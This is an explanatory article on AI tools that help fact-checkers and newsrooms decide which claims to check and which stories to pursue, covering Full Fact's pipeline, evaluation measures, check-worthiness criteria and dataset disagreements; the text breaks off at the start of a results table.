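# AI tools that help newsrooms choose what to fact-check and report, and how their choices are judged

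## What these tools do and the measures used to judge them

Fact-checking organisations and newsrooms take in far more material than their staff can read, and many now use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide what a person looks at first. The software scans speeches, articles, social media posts, broadcasts, documents or datasets, estimates how much attention each item deserves, and gives journalists a list ranked by that estimate. Fact-checkers, who establish whether public statements are accurate and publish what they find, use these tools to choose statements to check, while reporters use them to find stories.

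### Why selection is necessary

Full Fact is a British fact-checking charity that also licenses its software to other fact-checkers. In July 2025 the software picked up an average of 240,437 items a day that Full Fact or another user could have checked, according to Cunliffe-Jones and Dudfield (2025), in *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack*. The software removed more than 99% of them and left several dozen, from which Full Fact's staff wrote at most ten full checks a day. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* (2026) puts the year's total at just over 643 fact checks, an average of fewer than two a day.

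According to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021), a professional journalist can take several hours or days to check a single claim, because they have to find possible sources, judge how reliable each one is and compare them.

More fact-checking organisations cut full-time staff in 2025 (38.3%) than added them (23.4%), according to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), which surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries. Of these, 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees, 45.3% lost revenue during the year, and about three quarters called their finances vulnerable or in crisis. The share of organisations covering each topic also fell, most steeply for historical claims, from 59.9% to 40.1%, and climate science, from 75.2% to 55.5%. The results don't show whether organisations chose to narrow their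 scope or ran out of people. The Duke Reporters' Lab's worldwide count of fact-checking projects has fallen too. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, listed 437 active projects on June 1, 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped.

Technology companies provided much of the money for fact-checking but are withdrawing it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stopped paying fact-checkers in the United States in 2025, though its programme still supplied an average of 34.3% of the surveyed organisations' revenue that year. In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes, short corrections by ordinary users, in Latin America. Bell (2026), in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, reported that the company's work with professional fact-checkers there could end. The one comparison available suggests that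 users' notes have so far replaced little of that work. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

Full Fact's software can monitor more than it used to, but the charity has fewer staff. The tools processed about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday in early 2025, and according to Full Fact's *Who we are*, they can now monitor millions a day. Google, which provided more than £1m of the charity's £2.9m income in 2024, has stopped funding it. *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Full Fact cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its workforce, and that its head of public affairs said it was probably producing fewer fact checks than a year earlier. Better software finds more claims without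 adding anyone to check them, so the choice of which few to check matters more.

### Two jobs and the steps they share

These tools do two jobs. One is claim selection, which means identifying statements that should be fact-checked, and the other is news discovery, which means finding stories in documents, rows of data or events.

The steps are much the same. Full Fact's tools once brought a misreported study of prostate cancer screening to a fact-checker's attention, and Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) explains the route that such an item takes:

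1. Collect. The software gathers newspapers, television, radio, online video, social media posts and Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, and turns speech into text.
2. Extract. It splits the text into sentences and labels each claim with its topic, its type and the person making it.
3. Filter. It drops sentences that nobody could check, such as predictions. This reduces hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands, according to Full Fact.
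4. Score. It estimates how likely each remaining claim is to be worth a fact-checker's time.
5. Rank. Each morning it lists the highest-scoring claims under topic headings.
6. Choose. A fact-checker reads the list and decides, weighing prominence, repetition and possible harm among other things.

In the prostate case the fact-checker contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and alerted a newspaper, which corrected its coverage too.

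News discovery follows the same order with different material. When the US Department of Justice released more than 3.5 million documents about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Gretel Kahn of the Reuters Institute asked five newsrooms how they were searching them. The BBC extracted the files into its own database. The New York Times scanned the pages, extracted text from images, audio and video, and used AI to tag documents by concept. It also built an AI agent that answers reporters' questions about the files. *Epstein Files Engine* (2026) explains how this agent combines a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language) with signals of which material is new. Reporters make the final choice. The newspaper trains them to treat the output as "leads, not facts", according to the Online Journalism Awards' *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit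 for Investigative Journalism*, and they check every finding against the original document before publication.

News discovery is harder to automate in one respect, because nobody can say in advance what a correct answer looks like when reporters don't yet know what they are looking for. The Times's reporters began with about 30 names and a set of questions, and a good search engine can serve a reporter who already has a question. But Kirsten Danis, the newspaper's senior investigations editor, told Kahn that "the real challenge is finding the unknowns", and a ranking tool has to help with that.

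### The terms

A claim is a statement that something is the case, in a speech, article, post or broadcast. A checkable claim is one that evidence could confirm or refute. Guo and colleagues give two examples of uncheckable statements. Nobody can collect evidence for "I woke up at 7 am today", and "cubist art is beautiful" is a matter of taste. Developers don't all use these terms the same way. Full Fact defines a claim as "the checkable part of any sentence", yet it treats predictions as a type of claim and then filters them out because nobody can verify them. A buyer comparing how many "claims" two tools find therefore needs to know at which step each developer counted them.

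Check-worthiness is how much a claim deserves a fact-checker's limited time. It combines checkability with a judgement of value. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), for example, requires a message to contain a verifiable assertion that could affect or interest the general public. Liu, Gwizdka and Lease (2024), in *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness*, call check-worthiness "subjective, and even personal", which affects how it can be measured.

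Newsworthiness is how much an item deserves to be reported as news, and news values are the criteria journalists use to judge this, such as timeliness, impact, conflict and surprise. A lead is an item that might become a story after further reporting. For example, one of the BBC's main Epstein stories began when a listener searched the files for initials and place names and sent the newsroom an email she had found. Triage means sorting incoming items by priority before anyone works on them, whether to choose what to fact-check or what to report.

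Truth, check-worthiness and newsworthiness come apart easily:

- "Over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January" is check-worthy in Guo and colleagues' survey whatever the verdict. A check that confirmed it would still have been worth doing, because readers wanted to know.
- A report of an air crash may name the wrong type of plane. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, uses this case to show that a claim can be false and immaterial: readers still learn correctly that a plane crashed, why, and how many people died.
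- A finance minister who forecasts a recession next year will lead the news, and a fact-checker can do nothing with the forecast until next year. Full Fact's filter would remove the sentence.

A tool that does one job well may therefore do the other badly, and neither job is to detect lies. The sorting happens before anyone knows the fact-checkers' verdicts.

### Where the field came from

Researchers were studying how journalists select news long before the software existed. In 1965 the Norwegian researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge published twelve factors that, they argued, make a foreign event more likely to become news, including unexpectedness, negativity and the involvement of elite people or nations. Researchers have revised the list ever since, and *What makes a claim checkworthy?* (2025) applies this work, known as news value theory, to how fact-checkers choose claims.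 In 2014 the computer scientists Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel proposed splitting fact-checking into separate tasks for software, starting with identifying claims. A year later Naeemul Hassan and colleagues had professionals mark the check-worthy statements in US presidential debates. The 1,571 labelled statements were used to develop ClaimBuster, an early system for scoring sentences. From 2018 an annual research competition, CheckThat!, asked teams to rank statements by check-worthiness. Judging by the past editions listed in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), this task came first in the title of the 2024 edition and was absent from the 2025 title.

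News discovery developed separately. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies algorithms in journalism, gave the name computational news discovery to the use of algorithms to direct editors' attention to possible news before publication. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025) cites earlier tools including Reuters Tracer, which looked for breaking events on Twitter, and Klaxon, which alerts reporters when a web page changes.

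### The measures

Suppose a fact-checker has 20 claims to sort, of which 5 are worth checking. A tool shows 8 claims, and 4 of those are worth checking.

| | Worth checking | Not worth checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool shows it | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Tool leaves it out | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

Precision is the share of selected items that deserved selection, and recall is the share of deserving items that the tool selected. If a tool selects 8 items, and 4 of them are among the 5 that deserved selection, its precision is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.50 and its recall is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80. Low precision wastes the fact-checker's time. When recall is low, the fact-checker never sees some of the deserving claims, and this is much harder to notice because somebody has to read what the tool discarded.

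F1 combines precision and recall as their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here that is 0.80 ÷ 1.30, or 0.62. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a tool cannot get a high F1 if either one is low. A tool that showed all 20 claims would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.25, which gives an ordinary average of 0.63 but an F1 of 0.40. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is a poor guide when few items deserve attention. The example tool is right on 15 of the 20 claims, but so is a tool that shows none of them.

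F1 also doesn't reflect the order of a ranked list, which matters because fact-checkers start at the top. Precision at k is the precision among the first k items. If the 4 good claims are at positions 1, 2, 4 and 7 of the 8, precision at 3 is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67, and precision at 5 is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.60. If they are at positions 5 to 8, precision at 3 is zero, but F1 is still 0.62.

The order in which a tool ranks items matters more as the number of items grows. If 50 of 240,000 daily items are worth checking, a filter that finds all 50 and wrongly passes only 1% of the rest would hand over about 2,450 items, of which 2% deserve attention. For a team that can write ten checks, precision at 10 or 20 is a more useful measure of such a tool than any figure calculated over all the items.

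Other measures show how closely two sets of judgements match. Cohen's kappa suits yes-or-no decisions and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The tool and the fact-checker agree on 15 of the 20 claims, or 0.75. The fact-checker marks 25% of claims yes and the tool marks 40%, so by chance both would mark yes on 10% of claims and no on 45%, a total agreement of 0.55. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

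Correlation suits scores and rankings, and runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the fact-checker puts the 5 good claims in order of urgency, and the tool's scores put the same claims in the order second, first, third, fifth, fourth. Spearman's rank correlation squares the difference between each claim's two positions, adds the squares (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4), and computes 1 − 6 × 4 ÷ (5 × 24), which is 0.80. Correlation can be perfect even when two judges never give the same score, as when one editor scores every item exactly two points higher than another. Some forms of the intraclass correlation, a related measure for scores from two or more judges, are lower when there is such a gap.

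All these figures depend on who decided that those 5 claims were the right ones. The judges may be working journalists or lay raters, who have no journalistic training and are often paid online workers. In other cases nobody judges the items, and the developer uses a proxy label, a measurable stand-in such as front-page placement for newsworthiness. A field test, in which journalists use the tool on live material in their normal work, comes closest to the conditions a buyer cares about.

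Rater agreement, the degree to which people judging the same items independently give the same answers, limits what any score can mean. If a second fact-checker also picked 5 of the same 20 claims, and 3 of them matched the first one's choices, the second would have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.60 and a kappa of 0.47 when measured against the first. The tool had an F1 of 0.62 and a kappa of 0.44, so by these measures it is about as close to the first fact-checker as a colleague is. A developer who raised its F1 to 0.90 would mostly have trained it to match one person's preferences.

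## Deciding which claims deserve checking

A developer who wants software to imitate fact-checkers' choices has to know which judgements go into them.

### Ten factors

*Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* lists ten factors that fact-checkers have mentioned themselves or that earlier studies have identified.

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Checkable | The claim states a fact, such as a number or a place, that evidence can confirm or refute |
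| Likely false | The claim probably contains false information |
| Harmful | The claim hurts people or society, directly or indirectly |
| Of public interest | The claim concerns a subject many people care about, such as health, politics or current events |
| Widely spread | The claim is circulating across platforms, languages or countries |
| Urgent | Someone needs to check it at once because of damage it is doing or might do |
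| Likely to be believed | People who meet the claim will probably accept it |
| Hard to verify | Ambiguous wording, unreliable evidence or other obstacles prevent a full check |
| Already checked | Someone has published a fact-check of this claim or a similar one |
| At risk of amplification | A fact-check would probably bring the claim to people who had not heard it |

The last three usually count against a check, and the other seven count in favour.

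The list has no entry for the person who made the claim, yet 81% of the 70 fact-checking organisations surveyed in *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack* consider whether that person is influential. More of them consider the potential to cause specific harm now or soon (93%) and a large audience (83%). Fewer consider whether a check is feasible (71%), harm further in the future (54%), requests from readers (47%) and the political side of the claim (26%). These percentages count every organisation that considers a factor, even if it gives that factor little weight.

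For *The truth game*, Cazzamatta (2025) interviewed 40 fact-checkers and analysed 3,154 debunking articles from more than 20 organisations in eight countries. Fact-checkers considered a claim only if it was checkable in principle, the data and resources to check it existed, and it had spread widely enough that a fact-check would not amplify it. They then considered its prominence, timeliness and relevance, but the weight of these factors varied. For example, independent organisations put more value on requests from readers, while news agencies and established media put more on timeliness.

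A tool that ranks claims by their combined scores can place a claim nobody can check above one that can be checked. Suppose it rates claims from 0 to 1 for checkability, harm and spread, and ranks them by the average. A frightening prediction that nobody can check scores 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.67, so it ranks above a checkable claim that scores 0.6 on all three. A tool that required a minimum checkability score would drop the prediction.

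### How editorial meetings choose

Fact-checkers choose which claims to check mostly by talking to each other. Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues (2023), in *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support*, interviewed eight fact-checkers, editors and data scientists in late 2021, at Full Fact and at a large, unnamed British news organisation. Full Fact's team meets each morning to discuss claims that members put forward. They consider what exactly the speaker said, how many people have shared it and how much harm it could do. They also consider whether the speaker is a politician or a member of the public, and whether a newspaper ran the claim on its front page or on page 36.

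Staff from all the news organisation's bureaus hold two editorial meetings a day and talk on chat apps in between. One editor there judges claims by what the editor calls spread, severity and amplification. Spread includes whether a claim has crossed into other languages. Severity covers both harm and the speaker's influence. The editor gave the example of the tennis player Novak Djokovic, whose remarks against COVID-19 vaccines reached followers who probably had no connection with conspiracy theories.

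Fact-checkers can later decide to check a claim that first failed these tests. A fact-checker at the same organisation followed claims about ivermectin, an anti-parasite drug that some people promoted against COVID-19, for months before publishing anything. The team decided the claims had become harmful enough to check when large interest groups took them up, anti-vaccine groups began making money from the drug and people rushed to buy it.

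Fact-checkers also use meetings to settle what a claim means. A well-known author wrote in a weekly magazine that vaccines can't stop the coronavirus spreading. This could mean that some vaccinated people still catch and pass on the virus, which was true, or that vaccination makes no difference to the spread, which was false. The fact-checker read the rest of the article and concluded that the author meant the second. Software that scored only that sentence would have had no basis for choosing between the two meanings.

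Micallef and co-authors (2022) interviewed 21 fact-checkers and found their work largely manual and ad hoc. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* cites a separate set of interviews around the world that found "no established systematic approach towards claim prioritization". A team discussing a claim can consider context that no score contains. But unless the team records why it rejected a claim, a developer can learn only from the published fact-checks.

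### Factors that conflict

**Spread and harm.** The most widely heard claim may not be the most dangerous. Two people on a national television programme said that 90% of patients in hospital with COVID-19 were unvaccinated, but a fact-checker whom Procter and colleagues interviewed knew from recent work that the figure was about 36%. The speakers' main point, that vaccination greatly reduces the risk of going to hospital, was right, so the potential for harm was fairly low, but the claim had a large audience and had been repeated many times. The magazine article about vaccines had fewer readers but more potential for harm, because its author built a careful argument from data. The fact-checkers thought both worth checking. A tool would put the television claim first if it ranked by audience size and the magazine article first if it ranked by harm.

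**Spread and amplification.** Checking a false claim that few people have heard may introduce it to many more, but if fact-checkers wait until it has spread, the check reaches some people after they have believed it or acted on it. The ivermectin check came after people had started buying the drug. The risk of amplification also depends on the publisher. The British news organisation's editor worried about it partly because the organisation's audience is so large.

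A claim that is causing damage today may take weeks to check with experts. A team that prefers claims it can check quickly will publish more fact-checks but may leave out some of the most harmful claims.

Full Fact's software removes repeated claims, which saves work. But repetition was one of the fact-checker's reasons for checking the 90% figure, even though previous research had already supplied the true number. A tool can do better by attaching the old check to the new claim instead of hiding the claim. Meta used software of this kind to label 27 million additional posts in six months of 2024, according to an EU report cited in *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack*.

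### Why reach gets more attention than relevance

Reach has an advantage in these discussions because it can be measured. *What makes a claim checkworthy?* draws on interviews with ten fact-checkers from six organisations in Germany and Austria, conducted in August and September 2023. It also analyses every fact-check published between 2019 and 2023 by four organisations: the news agencies AFP and dpa, the non-profit newsroom Correctiv, and Faktenfuchs, the fact-checking team of a Bavarian broadcaster. These 4,959 articles contained links to 9,189 claims. A program separated those links from links to evidence, and human annotators checked its output on a sample of 596 articles.

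The fact-checkers used familiar news values such as timeliness and geographical closeness. They also used criteria specific to their work, such as whether they could verify the claim and what the person who started it intended. They wanted to reach people unsettled by misinformation who had not yet joined conspiracy circles. They feared that a premature check would spread a false claim further, so they used a claim's reach mainly to judge whether the public needed a check.

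The fact-checkers also cared about relevance, meaning how far a claim affects people personally, but they had no measure for it and discussed it in team meetings. Reach clearly influenced their decisions, and they could support their judgments of it with counts of likes and shares. The linked claims fit this account. Many came from alternative media, outlets that set themselves apart from the mainstream press, but fact-checkers checked much of this material only if it had also been shared on social media, where they could estimate its reach.

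The study shows which claims fact-checkers chose, but measuring how much reach raised a claim's chances would require a comparison with claims they saw and rejected. Link data also leaves out claims that have no web address, such as remarks in private conversations. The pattern still matters for tool builders because engagement counts are the easiest data to collect, and a ranking based on them adds to the advantage that widely shared claims already have.

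Those counts also measure attention rather than belief. A fact-checker told Procter and colleagues that search tools often miss sarcasm, including the British habit of repeating a statement to mock it. Each mocking post still adds to the claim's total.

### A model for judging harm

Most organisations name harm as a factor, but there is no count that measures it. Peter Cunliffe-Jones, a visiting researcher at the University of Westminster, developed a set of questions for judging harm and published them in his 2025 book, *Fake News: What's the Harm?* He compared 250 claims that fact-checkers had found inaccurate or misleading to see how those that contributed to harm differed from similar ones that did not. Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried his questions since 2024.

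Cunliffe-Jones defines harm as an injury that others can verify objectively, such as illness, violence, distorted public policy or damage to a business. A false belief or a passing emotion doesn't qualify. Users need evidence that claims of the same sort have caused such harm before, and evidence that the conditions for it exist now. They then work through three questions:

1. Would people who believed the claim have a substantively false understanding? A false report of someone's death would give them one. The air-crash report with the wrong type of plane would not, and the user records no potential for specific harm. Correct facts can also qualify if someone presents them out of context.
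2. Do enough people believe it to cause the harm in question? The number depends on the harm. Many thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" story, that powerful people were abusing children in the cellar of a Washington pizza restaurant, but it took only one of them to attack the restaurant. A boycott that hurts a large company needs thousands of believers.
3. Do the believers have the means and the motivation to act on it, either now or later if they keep hearing it?

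For the second question, users look at what people say and do in response to the claim. If there is no such evidence, they consider five things that make claims more credible: plausibility, ease of understanding, repetition and fit with a familiar story, emotional effect, and the apparent reliability of the source. A false claim can also cause harm when nobody believes it. For example, it can distress someone who has already suffered a trauma, or a wrong number can enter an official procedure.

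The claim that ivermectin cures COVID-19 shows how the questions work. The research behind the model includes a precedent for the harm, a study of Tanzanians with HIV who took their antiretroviral drugs less consistently when they sought a cure from a healer. On the first question, believers would have a false understanding if ivermectin did not work, and a fact-checker would need medical evidence to establish that. On the second, one believer is enough for harm to an individual, while strain on a health service would take thousands. The rush to buy the drug was evidence that people believed the claim. On the third, buyers clearly had both the means and the motivation. Months earlier, the first answer would have been the same but the other two would have been much weaker, so a score calculated only when the claim first appeared would have been out of date by the time people were rushing to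 buy the drug.

The example also shows a problem with using the model for triage. Answering the first question requires much of the fact-check that triage is supposed to come before. *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack* reports that users in the 2024 trial started from good-quality fact-checks, so the trial tested whether the model can sort claims that someone has already checked. Sorting those claims is useful for deciding which corrections to pursue. To choose what to check, a team could assume that the claim is false, answer the second and third questions, and investigate only if the potential harm is serious. Nobody has yet shown that this shortcut gives the same ranking as the full model.

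It is also unclear whether different users would reach the same answers. In the television case, one user might say that the 90% figure is like getting the type of plane wrong, because viewers still learned correctly that vaccination keeps people out of hospital. Another might say that it left viewers with the false belief that hardly any vaccinated people were in hospital. The first user would stop at question one and the second would carry on. Cunliffe-Jones calls consistency between people and organisations a challenge, and wants outside experts to review how consistently fact-checkers apply the criteria. He also wants independent researchers to compare the model's forecasts with what happens.

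The support so far comes from doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who studied the 2024 trial and concluded that the process could help fact-checkers focus on the most urgent claims. Neither of Cunliffe-Jones's articles reports how often two users reached the same answer. He argues that most people, including fact-checkers, overestimate how much harm false claims can do, so even an imperfect structured method may help. But the method requires precedents, so it favours harms that researchers have already studied.

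### How little organisations overlap

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, measured how often two large American fact-checkers, Snopes and PolitiFact, choose the same claims. They collected 22,349 fact-checks published between January 2016 and August 2022 and used software to find claims that matched in substance, even if worded differently. They found that 749 of Snopes's 11,639 claims (6.4%) had a match at PolitiFact, and 722 of PolitiFact's 10,710 (6.7%) had a match at Snopes. The researchers put the overlap at 6.5%.

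Snopes and PolitiFact rarely contradicted each other on claims both had checked. They gave the same rating to 521 of Snopes's 749 matched claims. The researchers read the other 228 and found one contradiction. Most of the other differences came from different rating scales (98 cases), a different focus (59) or claims that were similar but not identical (57).

The low overlap between Snopes and PolitiFact doesn't prove that they disagree about what deserves checking. Snopes follows its readers' questions, while PolitiFact concentrates on politics, and they may also avoid repeating each other's work. Limited time alone keeps overlap low when nobody can check everything. If two teams agreed on which 100 claims deserved a check, and each picked 10 of them at random, they would share one on average.

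Comparing fact-checkers' choices is fairer when they choose from the same speeches. *Is checkworthiness generalizable?* (Nenno, 2024) and *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (Allein and Moens, 2020) describe a dataset built from four debates in the 2016 US election campaign. Its makers looked up which of the 5,415 sentences nine fact-checking organisations had checked. At least one organisation had checked 880 sentences, at least two had checked 388, and all nine had checked just one. So 492 of the 880 sentences, or 56%, had been checked by only one of the nine.

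Measured overlap between fact-checkers depends heavily on the denominator. Chloe Lim compared fact-checks of 2016 presidential candidates by PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. PolitiFact had 1,178 and the Post had 325, according to Lee, Xiong and colleagues' *Matching claims appendix* (2023), and Nenno puts the number that both had checked at 77. That is 6.5% of PolitiFact's total and 24% of the Post's. Lee and colleagues give Lim's result as 10%, which is the figure you get by counting the 77 once for each organisation and dividing by the combined total of 1,503. Even if PolitiFact had also checked every claim the Post did, the overlap would have been only about 28% of PolitiFact's total.

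### Definitions of check-worthiness compared

Allein and Moens compared how fact-checking organisations explained their choices in 2020 with how researchers defined check-worthiness in the datasets they used to train software. The last column shows what each definition omits.

| Who uses it | What deserves a check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FactCheck.org | Factual statements that staff suspect are wrong, mostly by politicians who matter in the current election cycle | Claims that turn out to be well supported, which staff drop without publishing |
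| PolitiFact | Verifiable, significant and possibly misleading statements in the news that others may repeat | A separate test of harm |
| Snopes | Whatever readers search for, send in or ask about | Importance, which staff try not to judge, and claims nobody has asked about |
| Full Fact | Claims on topics of national interest for which sources and in-house expertise exist | How staff weigh harm and reach, which they discuss in meetings |
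| ClaimBuster dataset | Factual sentences whose truth the general public would want to know | Harm, spread, and sentences on which the best annotators disagreed |
| CheckThat! datasets, 2018 and 2019 | Sentences that FactCheck.org published a check of | Everything FactCheck.org had no time for or found well supported |
| COVID-19 tweets dataset | Tweets that annotators thought a professional should check | The annotators' reasons, unless the user consults its separate labels |

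Full Fact (2026) now says it checks claims in public debate that are "of public interest", an even broader criterion. The organisations also differ in how far they commit to political balance. PolitiFact told readers that it tries to balance coverage of Democrats and Republicans, while the International Fact-Checking Network, in its code, asks members only not to "unduly concentrate" on any one side.

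These differences have a large effect on training data. In the ClaimBuster dataset, 24% of debate sentences are check-worthy (4,849 of 20,617), compared with 3% in the 2018 CheckThat! dataset of debates and speeches (282 of 8,946) and 1% in the 2021 version (498 of 45,619). The rates differ largely because ClaimBuster's annotators marked whatever they thought the public would want to know, while the CheckThat! researchers counted only sentences that a fact-checking organisation had actually covered. A tool trained on the CheckThat! data therefore learns to ignore many claims that fact-checkers would have liked to check. Allein and Moens show a passage from a 2016 debate in which Mike Pence, then the Republican candidate for vice-president, made a series of claims about budgets, taxes and unemployment. The dataset marks some of them as check-worthy and leaves out others that look much the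 same.

Nenno found 2,684 sentences that appear in both ClaimBuster and the 2019 CheckThat! dataset, but only 76% of them have the same label in both. In four of the six pairs of datasets Nenno compared, the labels differed more systematically than chance would explain.

Separating the factors helps only if each label is well defined. The COVID-19 dataset labels several of them separately, and *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* reproduces those labels. A likely harmful tweet is one that "aims to and can" damage society, a person, a company or a product. Read literally, this definition excludes harmful mistakes by people who meant well. The public interest label depends on broad topics such as healthcare and political news, so a trivial remark about a hospital could qualify.

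Some researchers have concluded that software should find checkable claims and let people decide which ones are important. Nenno objects that this would leave fact-checkers with far too many claims, and proposes treating check-worthiness as a set of separate criteria, like news values, from which each organisation chooses its own. Disagreements between organisations would then be treated as different settings, not as errors in the data. But each criterion would have to be measurable, and the fact-checkers in Germany and Austria had no way to measure personal relevance.

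The prototype in *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness*, which 16 fact-checkers tried, had the same difficulty. It had sliders for only four of the ten factors (checkable, likely false, harmful and of public interest) because its designers had no suitable labelled data for the other six. Users could describe further criteria in their own words, and a large language model would sort the claims accordingly. That may work for a criterion such as political propaganda, which a model can look for in the text. But the risk of amplification depends on how many people have already heard the claim, which a model can't determine from the text alone.

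## Finding and ranking claims automatically

Before a tool scores claims, it has to transcribe, split and filter its material. It also sets aside repeats of claims that fact-checkers have already dealt with. An error at one step affects the later ones, and a claim dropped early never reaches the ranked list, however good the scoring is.

### From broadcasts and articles to claims

Radio is hard to monitor because a broadcast leaves nothing to search. Dubawa, the fact-checking project of a West African journalism centre, therefore built a tool that records and transcribes programmes. *Unmasking "Fake News"*, a 2023 poster by Okewunmi, Akinremi and Anipah, gives an example of a transcription error. A transcription service that specialises in African languages turned "Atiku did not pick Wike as his running mate", a sentence about two Nigerian politicians, into "Article did not pick Wicket as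 his running mate". The tool still listed the sentence as a claim, but a search for either man would miss it, and so would software looking for earlier fact-checks about them.

Mixed languages cause more trouble than accents. GIJN's *How Journalism Groups in Africa Are Building AI Tools to Aid Investigations* reports that the Nigerian journalist Rejoice Taddy used Dubawa's tool to successfully transcribe an unclear recording in Nigerian English and Pidgin after other software had failed. The tool did poorly on a clip that mixed English and Hausa, even on the English parts, so she transcribed it by hand.

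Some tools also translate. Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2026), in *MultiCW*, used machine translation to build a set of claims in 16 languages and then checked samples of the output. For Czech, Slovak and Polish, they found problems in 13 of 150 formal texts and 32 of 150 informal ones. For example, the software translated the band name Judas Priest word for word.

Splitting text into sentences removes context. "It has doubled since then" may be the most important claim in a speech, but nobody can score it without knowing what doubled and since when. A developer can supply the neighbouring sentences or details about the statement, such as the speaker's name. According to *When Hate Meets Facts*, Laura Majer and Jan Šnajder tested both on language models in 2024, and the details improved results more than the neighbouring sentences did.

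The software then has to find the claims in the sentences. Full Fact asks generative models (language models that produce text) questions such as "Who is claiming what in this article?", because the answer is in the article itself. Ismail writes in *Building AI That Knows Africa* that Dubawa's developers started by training a model to tell claims from questions. But a question can contain a claim, such as the accusation in "Why did the minister hide the report?" Hyben and colleagues found that their models tended to miss sarcastic or implied claims in informal posts and to flag trivial facts in formal text.

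Filtering out uncheckable claims is riskier, because its mistakes are hard to notice. Nyariki (2025), in *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections*, reports that in 2019 Full Fact's engineers adapted Google's language model BERT to sort claims by type, using tens of thousands of sentences that people had labelled. The types include predictions, which the software drops, and claims about quantities or cause and effect. A filter that gives each sentence only one label may drop a checkable claim along with a prediction, as in "Unemployment has doubled and will double again."

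A bad filter can also look accurate if it is tested only on opinions. *When Hate Meets Facts* tested 12 openly available language models on claims from a white supremacist forum. Llama-8B, one of the smaller models, recognised 99% of the opinions and other non-factual statements in hateful messages but only 3% of the check-worthy claims.

### Matching repeated claims

Software must recognise repeated claims before it can set them aside. Corney (2022), in *Searching News Media for Repeated Claims*, counts two claims as a match when they have the same truth conditions, meaning the same facts would make both true. Wording is therefore a poor guide to whether claims match. For example, "One in ten adults is out of work" matches "10% of adults have no job", but "Unemployment rose last month" does not match the identical sentence from a year earlier, because it refers to a different month.

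Full Fact's first method turned every sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The closer the directions of two vectors, the more similar the sentences should be. But the method often confused different people or places, so a sentence about waiting lists in Wales could match a fact-check about waiting lists in Scotland. The developers added software that recognises names and parts of speech, and trained another model to estimate the probability of a match. More recently they added a generative model. Full Fact says it needs far fewer examples and so adapts more easily to new languages.

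The newsletter News Machines reports that Full Fact's system makes 10 million comparisons a day and finds only dozens of genuine matches. If it wrongly matched one pair in 100,000, it would produce 100 false alerts a day, which would outnumber the real ones.

A person still has to follow up on a match. When several members of Parliament repeated a misleading claim about migrant numbers, the alerts let Full Fact ask them for corrections without researching the claim again. The fact-checker also has to confirm that the old verdict still holds, since new statistics can make a false claim true.

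### Three ways to score a claim

The oldest way to score claims is to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on sentences that people have labelled. ClaimBuster set the pattern with three classes, which *When Hate Meets Facts* still uses:

- Check-worthy factual statements contain a factual claim that matters enough to the public to deserve a check, such as "The government has cut taxes for low-income households."
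- Unimportant factual statements contain a factual claim of little public interest, such as "I first visited this town in 1994."
- Non-factual statements are opinions, wishes, rhetorical questions and the like, such as "We deserve better leaders."

A simple classifier uses the words and short phrases in a sentence to estimate the probability that the sentence belongs to a class. The prototype in *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* has four classifiers, one for each of its built-in factors. Its designers trained them on two thirds of a set of 4,542 tweets about COVID-19, and they were right about 70% to 75% of the time. Classifiers like these need little computing power, but they have few familiar words to work from when a new subject brings new vocabulary.

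Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on a great deal of general text and trains it further on labelled sentences. The model has already learned that "jobless" and "unemployed" mean much the same, so it copes better with unfamiliar wording. It still needs many labels. *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Amatya, V and Setty, 2026) describes a model fine-tuned on 84,312 labelled examples, which a fact-checking start-up runs for its customers. If editors change their minds about what deserves a check, the developers have to label new examples and train the model again.

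The newest approach is to give a general language model written criteria and ask it for a score. The instructions in Amatya and colleagues' study describe six levels of check-worthiness. Claims with high stakes for society, or based on statistics or studies, rank highest. Isolated incidents and hearsay rank low, and opinions, slogans and predictions do not count. The model receives one example of each level and returns a score from 0 to 1 with a reason of up to 100 words. Editors can change the criteria by rewriting a paragraph, but running a large model on every incoming sentence is too slow and expensive for a small company.

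### Results from 2026

Three studies from 2026 tested these approaches. In the table, the general models worked from instructions and had no training on the labelled sentences.

| Study and material | Languages | Best fine-tuned model | Best general model | Measure |
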